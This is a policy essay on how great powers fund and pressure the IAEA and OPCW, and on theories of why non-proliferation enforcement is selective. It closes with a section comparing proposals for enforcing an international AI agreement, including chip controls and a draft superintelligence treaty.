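The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* divides the IAEA's budget into three parts: a regular budget that all members must pay into, a technical cooperation fund, and extra voluntary contributions from governments.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains how the agency divides its regular budget among members. The agency starts from the UN's scale, which mainly reflects national income. It then raises the share of the largest payer, the United States, from 22 to 25 per cent and multiplies nearly everyone else's by about 0.96 so that the shares total 100 per cent. The proposed bill for 2026 was €439 million, counting one dollar as one euro, including €172 million for safeguards. Some poorer members still get a discount on the safeguards part, and 32 other states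 make up the difference.

Applying this formula to the current UN rates gives roughly these shares:

| Member | Share of the regular budget | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | €110 million |
| China | 19% | €84 million |
| Japan | 6.7% | €29 million |
| Germany | 5.5% | €24 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | €17 million |
| France | 3.7% | €16 million |
| Russia | 2% | €9 million |

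China paid only about 1 per cent of the UN's budget in 2000, so its financial influence is recent. Russia has almost none and has to rely on votes and vetoes.

Members get no extra votes for paying more, but they face very little penalty for paying late. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) point out in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears. A government can therefore withhold a whole year's dues and still vote on the budget.

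The United States has openly used its dues as leverage at least once. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the IAEA's General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The Americans walked out, suspended their participation and withheld their money. They returned early in 1983, after Hans Blix, then Director General, confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The pressure secured an ally's place in the organisation but did not affect any inspector's finding.

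### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Board that late payments had left the agency seriously short of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. By May 2026 unpaid dues had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's assessment, an increase that the EU (2026) called unprecedented. In June Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the agency's members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency was still inspecting Bushehr in September, so enough money must have arrived to keep it operating.

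Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget and have both been paying later and later. They call the delays "bullying behaviour".

The OPCW is in worse trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because the United States had not paid all it owed. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of weapons in Syria may have to stop. The United States had also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

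This seems to be part of a wider pattern of late American payments to the whole UN system, rather than punishment for unwelcome findings. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reports that in August the United States planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed the UN. By the end of that month, it had also paid nothing for 2026 to the UN's food and agriculture agency, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). Even in normal years it pays most international bodies late, and has done so since the early 1980s. Washington also supports the OPCW's work in Syria. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department itself had described the two affected agencies as advancing American security.

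The damage does not depend on the motive. A budget gap could halt the inspectors' work in Syria as effectively as a Russian veto.

Voluntary contributions work differently, because the donor decides what they are for. From the 1980s the main Western contributors held the regular budgets of UN agencies flat, first in real terms and later in cash terms. As the IAEA took on more members and harder cases, it filled the gap with voluntary contributions. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, an American budget document, sets aside $95 million for the IAEA, nearly as much as the compulsory American share. China has become a large donor too. Carlson and Tilemann worry that this gives donors too much say over the agency's priorities. It probably does, although choosing which programmes get more money is very different from choosing what inspectors conclude.

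### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, a year before his first was due to end. Two years later the United States set out to remove him, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation's finances and taking initiatives without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was that he had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and complicated the case for war.

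John Bolton led the American campaign to remove Bustani. In March 2002 a no-confidence motion against him won 17 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions would not count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Washington was reportedly ready to withhold its dues, 22 per cent of the budget, if he stayed.

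Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that if members could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Members could still dismiss a director for serious misconduct, but only after a fair procedure that gave the director a chance to respond. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost earnings and €50,000 in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani did not get the job back.

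The United States could not have done this alone, because it needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It got them because so many governments that disliked the campaign abstained instead of voting no.

### ElBaradei's third term

The United States tried something similar at the IAEA and failed. Mohamed ElBaradei, whose second term was due to end in 2005, had contradicted Washington over Iraq and was resisting it over Iran. American officials argued that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, a principle that the main Western contributors had adopted but not always applied. In December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. Officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of improper conduct.

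The administration also looked for someone to run against ElBaradei. Its preferred candidate, the Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, would not run, and no one else came forward before the nomination deadline. In June 2005 the United States dropped its objection and the Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

The rules made it easier to block ElBaradei's reappointment than to remove Bustani. The IAEA's Board needs a two-thirds majority to appoint a Director General, so 12 of its 35 members could have stopped him. But after the invasion of Iraq turned up no nuclear programme, few governments wanted to punish ElBaradei, who had told them there was none.

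The next appointee, Yukiya Amano, suited Washington better. He won in 2009 with American support, and a cable from the US mission in Vienna that autumn, later leaked, described him as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision". Even so, his agency's reports weakened the US case for leaving the Iran deal in 2018.

### Who will lead the IAEA next?

Findlay describes the Director General as the agency's "reporter in chief" when a state breaks the rules, so it matters who that person owes the job to. Grossi's second term runs until December 2027, but he may leave sooner because he is running for UN Secretary-General, and the winner takes office on 1 January 2027. Geo News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) called him the frontrunner in July.

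By November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had overtaken Rafael Grossi. She led the Security Council's eighth informal ballot with 12 votes in favour and 3 against, according to *Grynspan se consolida como principal candidata y Grossi sigue a la expectativa* (Idiart, 2026). That ballot did not reveal which votes came from permanent members. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) reports that Grossi came second in the latest poll, with 9 in favour and 4 against. Analysts doubted that Russia and China would accept a candidate they see as close to Washington.

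Rafael Grossi, the serving head of the IAEA, has been asking all five permanent members of the Security Council to support his candidacy for UN Secretary-General while reporting on Iran, an issue that divides them. Iran accuses him of partisanship, though the central findings against Iran rest on an investigation that began years before his candidacy. The conflict of interest is still real, and a rule barring a serving Director General from running for Secretary-General would remove it.

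### Why inspectors need other people's intelligence

Inspectors can check a declared plant with their own seals, cameras and samples. Finding an undeclared one depends on clues such as a suspicious purchase, a defector's account or an unusual building, and the governments with the best spies and satellites usually get these clues first.

North Korea was the first big test. In 1992 the IAEA's laboratory work suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs then showed what looked like a hidden waste site at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. In February 1993 Blix had the photographs shown to the Board in a closed session, and within days the Board backed his demand for a special inspection. The photographs were persuasive because they fitted the agency's own measurements.

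The agency still tries to handle such material this way. Analysts compare a tip with inspection records, environmental samples, commercial satellite images and trade data, look for independent sources, and ask the accused state to explain. For its 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work, the IAEA used its own information and information from more than ten governments.

Inspectors can also expose a bad tip by checking it. Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that supposedly documented a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency's staff quickly discovered that they were forged, partly through ordinary internet searches. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited a constitution that Niger had already replaced.

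The IAEA can deal with a false accusation more easily than with withheld intelligence. It can test what a government hands over, but it has no way of knowing what the government has kept back, as happened with intelligence about the Syrian reactor.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

In Iraq, the inspectorate also became a source of intelligence for the United States. UNSCOM needed help from the start. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane in 1991, and Israel later supplied leads. In 1996, as Iraq got better at moving documents and equipment before inspections, UNSCOM began intercepting the radio communications of the Iraqi units hiding them. It relied on American, British and Israeli help to decode the recordings. By 1998 the United States had largely taken over the operation, and UNSCOM staff complained that they saw little of the intelligence it produced.

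In January 1999, weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces, which hid weapons but also protected him. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system for three years without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who headed UNSCOM until 1997, later said that governments had pressed for information outside its mandate, including Saddam Hussein's movements.

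Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, mostly as an excuse to obstruct them, and now it had evidence. The scandal was not the only reason UNSCOM ended, because the permanent members were already divided over sanctions. But it made the inspectors' return much harder to defend, and it gave states later suspected of violations, including Iran, an argument against opening their sites.

At UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, Blix insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors.

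### Seats on the Board

The IAEA Statute reserves seats on the Board for the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Each June the outgoing Board designates ten of these states, then adds the most advanced state from any of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this produces 13 one-year seats. The great powers keep theirs year after year, as do countries such as Canada, Germany, India and Japan. The Board's other members are elected for two-year terms and must then normally step down.

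Long service on the IAEA's Board matters because the Board draws up the budget and chooses the Director General. A government that always holds a seat develops expertise, contacts and knowledge of past bargains that a new member with a small mission cannot match. In 1999 the IAEA's member states approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

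The criterion for designated seats is technical, but the Board has not always followed it. In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt rather than South Africa because of apartheid, even though Western states objected and South Africa had by far the more advanced nuclear industry.

A seat on the Board also offers less protection than a veto. In March 2022 the Board condemned Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites by 26 votes to 2. IAEA staff have since been stationed at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant, and Carlson and Tilemann count more than 360 public reports from the agency on events there. In June 2026 Russia, also speaking for China and Iran, objected to an item about Iran on the Board's agenda (Russian Federation 2026), but the agency continued to report.

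### What the inspectors said about Iraq in 2003

The United States had all these advantages before the invasion of Iraq. It was the largest financial contributor, held a permanent seat on the Board, had just removed the head of the OPCW and supplied much of the intelligence. Blix later recalled Vice President Dick Cheney telling him and ElBaradei at a meeting in October 2002 that Washington was ready to discredit the inspections.

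ElBaradei and Blix still contradicted the American case in public. American officials said that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Council satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence of a clean-up before an inspection. Nine days later, with Powell in the room, Blix said that the movements might just as well have been routine. UNMOVIC also checked the tips it received, and Blix said afterwards that inspectors had found something at only three of the suggested sites they visited, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Four days before the invasion, Cheney responded that ElBaradei was "wrong".

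Blix's January 2003 report criticized Iraq and helped the American argument. This makes his later reports more credible, because it shows he was not an opponent of Washington.

This is strong evidence that funding an inspectorate, or helping to choose its leader, does not give a state control over its conclusions. But Blix and ElBaradei had unusual protection, because France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue and would have defended them. An inspector whose findings annoyed all five permanent members of the Security Council would not have that protection. There is clearer evidence that great powers influence what inspectors can afford to examine, what they are told, and when and how bluntly they report, as with the British advice to Amano about Syria. Such pressure leaves fewer traces when it succeeds, so inspectorates are probably somewhat less independent than they appear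 from the public record.

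## Why is enforcement selective, and does it still deter?

Punishing a violator is burdensome, and the few states able to do it usually want other things from the violator too. This explains much of why enforcement has been selective in the cases so far. Given that selectivity, the spread of nuclear weapons looks surprisingly slow. More than 30 states have explored building them, but only nine have them today. Either the threat of punishment works better than the Security Council's record suggests, or something else has held most governments back.

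### Do violators need punishing at all?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments tend to keep their treaties and that many breaches are not deliberate. In their view, a government negotiates a treaty to suit its own interests, often after long bargaining among its ministries. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely because they have no time to weigh its advantages and disadvantages again at every decision, and an official who proposes to break it has to win over all the others.

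Chayes and Chayes called this an assumption and doubted that anyone could test it statistically. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record.

Political scientists of the managerial school attribute most breaches to ambiguous treaty texts, governments that lack the money or skill to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. They recommend talking to governments, helping them comply and making their conduct more transparent. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

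The best-known critics of the managerial school are Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is generally good but thought the school had drawn the wrong lesson from it, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may choose undemanding ones. They imagined a school board member who hears few mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

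Downs and colleagues describe a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff agree to cut it. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5 per cent cut holds if a cheater can expect two periods of high tariffs in return. No retaliation, even if it lasts for ever, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

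The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. It also suggests why both schools can find support in the same treaty. The NPT required very little of a country that had never thought of building a bomb, and a great deal of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. A managerial approach suited the American and Russian delays in destroying chemical weapons, which were caused by local opposition and a lack of money. It was no use against the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was a deliberate violation.

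### Who gets punished?

One explanation, drawn from breaches of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, is that enforcement depends on the scale of the breach and the identity of the violator. Governments follow a treaty's enforcement procedure when the breach is large, but handle small breaches through consultation and cooperation, whatever the text prescribes. The permanent members of the Security Council and their allies largely escape punishment, however large the breach.

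This fits Iraq in 1991 and South Korea in 2004 well, but it fits some other cases less well. Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium led to a formal finding of non-compliance, and Syria lost its voting rights at the OPCW while Russia was fighting on its side. The United States also privately threatened South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it protected, with serious consequences. Great powers can shield their allies from the Security Council more reliably than from other penalties, some of which they impose themselves.

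Kaplow's statistical study, *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, tests whether enforcers judge a violator by the other agreements it has joined. In this theory, a state that has joined many looks easier to win back through diplomacy and less dangerous if diplomacy fails. Enforcers consider the whole set because membership in a single treaty shows only whether a state is in or out, not how committed it is.

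To measure this, Kaplow gave every state a yearly score based on 22 agreements on nuclear non-proliferation and security. The method resembles the one political scientists use to place legislators on a left–right scale from their votes. It lets some agreements count for more than others and accounts for which states are eligible to join each one.

Kaplow then paired every potential enforcer with every state that had nuclear weapons or a programme to develop them, for each year from 1957 to 2001, which gave about 30,000 observations. In 0.6 per cent of them, the potential enforcer threatened or imposed sanctions to keep strategic materials from the other state. In 0.1 per cent, it attacked the other state's nuclear facilities or considered doing so.

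States with higher scores were less likely to face sanctions or attacks. Among the pairs with a real risk of sanctions, the chance of sanctions was about 9 percentage points lower for states with fairly high scores than for states with fairly low ones. For attacks, the difference was about 10 points. Enforcers were also easier on states with scores similar to their own and on states that voted like them at the UN.

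NPT membership had the opposite effect. With other factors held constant, it multiplied the odds of sanctions by four to eight, depending on the model version. A violator is apparently most likely to be sanctioned if it has signed the NPT but few other agreements. This partly supports the lawyers' view that states are punished more for breaking a promise than for never having made one, and it fits the gentler treatment of India and Israel.

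Kaplow also tested the model on data not used to build it. When it predicted sanctions, it was right 63 per cent of the time, 13 points better than a model without the scores.

The results for attacks are less certain because they rest mostly on attacks that governments considered. Kaplow found no significant pattern among the few carried out. The data also end before the disputes over Iran and Syria, and friendly states may have faced pressure that isn't in the data, such as quiet warnings about troops or loans. Kaplow made the argument again in *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, and still held that enforcement is always at the discretion of the punishing state.

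### Why an enforcer may hide a violation

All of this assumes the other governments know about the breach. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) argues that an enforcer sometimes has good reason to hide the breach from them.

The model has three states, which are A, B and an enforcer. A may secretly break the rules. The enforcer finds out, and learns how much pressure it can put on A. It then publicises or conceals the violation. If the enforcer publicises it, A can back down or accept punishment. B, which knows only what the enforcer reveals, decides last whether to break the rules too.

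B might do so for two reasons. It may need to defend itself against A, which Carnegie and Carson call the threat mechanism. Or it may conclude that cheating is common and does little harm to a state's reputation, which they call the pessimism mechanism. An earlier paper by Kaplow (2014) starts from the similar idea that a state's willingness to comply can depend on what it learns about everyone else.

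The enforcer's best choice depends on how A and B would react:

| | B would break the rules if it knew | B would comply anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A would back down under pressure | Publicise | Publicise |
| A would not back down | Conceal | Publicise |

Suppose, for illustration, that complying is worth 3 to B, and that a bomb is worth 1 if A has none but 5 if A has one, because B then needs it for defence. If A is complying, B loses 2 by arming. If A is arming, B gains 2. B therefore arms only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be arming. As long as the enforcer's silence leaves B thinking that the chance is one in four, B complies. If B learned that A had a bomb, it would arm too.

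With the same numbers, concealment can also fail. If B comes to suspect that the enforcer often hides violations, silence no longer reassures it. Once B puts the chance above one half, it arms even without any news. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, might sometimes help.

In the formal model, each additional complier adds the same value, so A's violation does not reduce what B gets from complying. B's choice depends on A's only through the need for self-defence. The evidence for the pessimism mechanism therefore has to come from the documents.

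Carnegie and Carson used declassified American records to examine secret military nuclear programmes from the late 1960s on. They coded each one by whether American officials expected the state to give in, how many other states they expected to arm in response, and how strong the non-proliferation regime was at the time. They checked whether the United States had shared what it knew with other governments, international bodies or the public. It had concealed only the five programmes for which their model predicted concealment: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990.

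The records show that American officials had concluded by 1969 that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or bombs of their own. They also worried about more distant countries, and *The New York Times* named India, Japan and Sweden. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The newspaper reported on the arsenal in 1970, but official silence left other governments room for doubt.

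The United States did not hide Brazil's nuclear programme, even though Brazil was just as unlikely to give in. Argentina was the only neighbour likely to respond, and the two countries were already talking to each other about nuclear energy. American pressure annoyed both of them so much that it brought them closer together. Brazil ended the programme in 1990 and joined the NPT in 1998.

The documents are good evidence that American officials thought this way, but weaker evidence that it was their main reason. Israel, Pakistan and, for much of the period, South Africa and Iraq were useful to Washington against the Soviet Union or Iran, so a wish to protect those relationships would have led it to conceal nearly the same programmes. India fits that explanation less well. Iraq was the only one of the five that belonged to the NPT while the United States was concealing its programme. Carnegie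 and Carson count the other four as violators of a wider norm, though those states had broken no NPT obligation.

### How much does a weak last step matter?

For a government considering cheating, the chance of punishment depends on every step between the violation and the response. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 0.8 chance of detecting the violation. If they do, there is a 0.7 chance that the IAEA Board makes a finding, then a 0.7 chance that it reports the case to the Security Council, and then a 0.3 chance that the Council acts. The chance that the violation leads to Council action is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 12 per cent.

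Perfect inspectors would raise the chance of a penalty from 12 per cent to only about 15 per cent, while doubling the chance that the Council acts would raise it to about 24 per cent. A penalty would then have to be just over four times as large as the gain from cheating to outweigh it, rather than more than eight times as large.

The steps are less separate in practice than the multiplication implies. Governors on the Board think about what the Council will do before they vote, so a deadlocked Council probably lowers the earlier figures too. The sum also leaves out punishment by states acting alone. Suppose there is an even chance that a powerful state punishes any detected violation that the Council does not:

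| | Council only | Council, or a state acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 12% | 46% |
| Perfect detection | 15% | 57% |
| Chance of Council action doubled | 24% | 52% |

A violator now has close to an even chance of being punished, although the Council is as weak as before. Better detection also becomes more valuable than a more active Council, because a state acting alone does not have to wait for the Board. But the second column applies only to states that a great power is willing to punish. For a close ally of the United States, the first column may be more accurate, and if other permanent members also want to protect that ally, even 12 per cent is too high.

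Detection can also deter without punishment. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that governments can expect to gain less from cheating if they are likely to be discovered. A secret bomb programme is worth less if the neighbours find out in time to respond. The argument is weaker for a government that can finish the bomb anyway, as North Korea did.

### Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

Part of the answer is that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons, so no enforcer had to threaten them. Kaplow counts 18 states that have actively sought the weapons since 1940, apart from the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Nine of the 18 did so while they belonged to the treaty, and of those nine only North Korea has nuclear weapons today.

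Coe and Vaynman (2015) built a theory of the regime on this difference between the many and the few. Scholars had usually described the NPT either as a grand bargain between the nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, or as a cartel through which the superpowers keep everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account is complete without the other.

The model has two superpowers and a group of other states. The other states decide whether to seek nuclear weapons, and the superpowers decide whether to stop them, which the model assumes nobody else can do. Most of the other states would rather live in a world where few have the bomb than in one where everybody does, and they will not seek it as long as they expect their rivals not to. A few want the bomb whatever their rivals do.

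Somebody has to coerce the few states that won't comply willingly, because otherwise their neighbours lose their reason for restraint and the bargain collapses. The superpowers can do this only because there are few such states, and that is true only as long as the rest comply willingly.

The superpowers also have to restrain their allies together. If one held back its allies while the other let its allies arm, the first would bear the burden of restraint and end up worse off. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the two governments reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and made it work to other states' disadvantage.

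In their account, Washington and Moscow could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. Then France tested one and became a more difficult ally within NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. Both superpowers concluded that the drawbacks of nuclear-armed allies outweighed the advantages.

Coe and Vaynman used archival records of the NPT negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They report that the superpowers pressed reluctant states to join, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and did not help each other's clients towards a bomb. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found little effect.

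Historians have found problems with this account. Leopoldo Nuti, a specialist in Italian nuclear policy, set out several in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews by Maddux, Macdonald and others. Italy fought the NPT hard and did not ratify it until 1975, but the data set lists it as an early supporter that needed no pressure. The United States also used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow, which contradicts the claim that neither superpower meddled in the other's bloc. And Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria suggest that a smaller power can stop a programme too.

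None of these problems invalidates the argument. Italy did join in the end, but if it needed persuading, the superpowers had more work to do than the data suggest. Israel's attack on Iraq is a doubtful example of stopping a nuclear programme, because it led to a better-hidden one.

Nuti's broader objection is more serious. He thinks the superpowers drew closer because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength and both sides wanted to stabilise Europe, above all by keeping the bomb out of West German hands, and that non-proliferation was partly a result of their improved relations. He cites the historian Balazs Szalontai, whose research shows that Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT in the late 1960s because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance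 China, so Moscow did not criticise the test.

If Nuti is right, the superpowers enforced the rules together only when doing so served a larger purpose. This explains selective enforcement better than Coe and Vaynman's model does, because in the model every additional nuclear state threatens the bargain. The model better explains why so many states trusted the treaty enough to join. The political scientist Julia Macdonald found Coe and Vaynman's argument convincing, but noted that their model was designed for a world with two superpowers.

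Other accounts, including Miller's work on the threat of American sanctions, give more of the credit to Washington alone. Bell (2023) lists sanctions, control over civilian nuclear supplies, deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of sight, and the effort to persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they had after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Alliances also removed much of the need for a bomb, but protection may not have been enough by itself. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969, concludes that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Neither this threat nor the kind of pressure the United States put on South Korea and Taiwan could work on Iran or North Korea, which had no comparable protector to lose.

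It is impossible to say how much each of these contributed, because they developed together and often applied to the same countries. But the threat of Security Council sanctions probably contributed only a small part. The Council did not impose mandatory sanctions over a nuclear programme until the 1990s, and by then most of the countries that could have built a bomb had already decided against it.

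### Can three rivals still work together?

If the regime depends on great powers jointly coercing violators, the vetoes over North Korea and Iran appear to mark the regime's end. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026 by the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, traces the decline in cooperation. Russian cooperation weakened after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China began to push for sanctions relief for North Korea in 2018 and more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil from pre-2020 levels.

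The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT during the Vietnam War, with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, so rivalry alone cannot explain selective enforcement. They cooperated because each thought that more nuclear states would weaken its own position. Russia now has more to lose by enforcing the rules, because it would have to put pressure on North Korea, which sends it ammunition and soldiers.

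The Quincy Institute argues that the United States, Russia and China all still gain from cooperation. The NPT recognises Russia and China as nuclear powers and denies that status to almost all their neighbours. If the treaty fails, the next states to build nuclear weapons could be American allies on their borders, several of which have the technology to do so. Russia and China have good reason to fear this, much as Moscow once feared a West German bomb.

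But that fear gives them little reason to punish Iran or North Korea, unless they believe that leniency there will lead Japan or South Korea to build a bomb. They can also leave it to the United States to restrain those two countries, since it has its own reasons to do so. Cooperation is also harder among three powers than between two, because each has to trust both of the others to control their friends, and any one of them can profit by protecting a state that the other two are punishing. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. China did so on North Korea for a few months that year, but has not since.

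The condition that Coe and Vaynman describe has weakened a great deal for states that one of the three great powers protects, but it has not disappeared for other states. No great power is openly helping a new country build a nuclear weapon, and a government without a protector would still face pressure from at least one of them.

Protection at the Security Council does not make a state safe either. Russia and China could veto a panel of experts on Iran, but they did not stop the United States from bombing Iran. A government is now deterred less by the Council than by what it expects the United States to do. That is hard to predict, since the United States left a deal that Iran was keeping and later attacked in the middle of negotiations. The threat of punishment gives a state little reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

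## Who could enforce an international agreement on AI?

No institution could make the United States or China keep an agreement on AI against its will. Each could retaliate against the other, as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear treaties. The two could do more to enforce an agreement against other countries, because leading AI systems run on chips made by a few companies in a few countries. But they would have to act together, and they have not agreed to do so in their 2026 talks.

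### What the proposals take from the IAEA

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use, but did not explain what would happen if a government refused. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of such an agency a month later.

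Training a leading AI model, like enriching uranium, takes equipment that is expensive and hard to hide, which makes the comparison with nuclear technology appealing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of items with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspectors could also measure computing power, roughly as they weigh uranium. In 2024, a common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model.

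Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to check that each country regulates its AI developers properly. A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. The IAEA has no such power, although the main exporters of nuclear technology apply a similar rule themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats enforcement separately from verification and compares it to collecting taxes. Some enforcement happens in advance, as when an employer withholds tax from wages. Licences and limits built into the chips would block forbidden training before it started. The rest happens afterwards, like a demand for back taxes, when regulators seize illicit chips or fine data centres. A government can do these things to a company on its own territory, but they help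 less when the violator is the government itself or a company it wants to protect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Under Article XII, parties could take "Protective Actions" against a state that was trying to build superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to prevent them. A review would check that nobody was abusing the article. In its notes to the draft, the institute accepts narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed. It argues that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but that an explicit rule deters better and makes misuse easier to limit.

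| Proposal | Penalty | Who would apply it | If the violator were the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | No imports of advanced chips | Exporting governments | Little effect on the United States; China already cannot buy the best American chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Refused licences, seized chips, fines | Regulators | Its own regulators would have to act against it |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | "Protective Actions", up to air strikes | Other parties, subject to review | Risk of war between nuclear powers |

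None of these penalties would have to wait for a Security Council vote, although international law would normally require one for air strikes on a state that had not attacked anyone. An agency copied directly from the IAEA would depend on the Council, because the IAEA Statute sends cases of non-compliance there.

The IAEA can ask for access and report a refusal, but it cannot veto anything. The five governments with vetoes on the UN Security Council are also the ones that the NPT does not require to accept inspection. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that universities and research funders should be able to block military uses of AI research, and it overstates the IAEA's power by citing it as a model of "veto power".

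### Inspecting the enforcers

That exemption is unfair, but it has kept the great powers' own nuclear programmes out of most disputes over enforcement. When the permanent members agreed to penalise Iraq or North Korea, none of them was itself facing an IAEA report.

An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out most of what it was meant to control, because the companies that build the most capable models are American and Chinese. Inspectors would need access to data centres in both countries, and either government could veto any Security Council penalty against it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes, but not from votes on sanctions.

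In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, on condition that no permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States, could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. The Soviets were secretly working on a bomb and expected to be outvoted in the UN of the time. They also objected that the United States would keep its own bombs until the controls were working.

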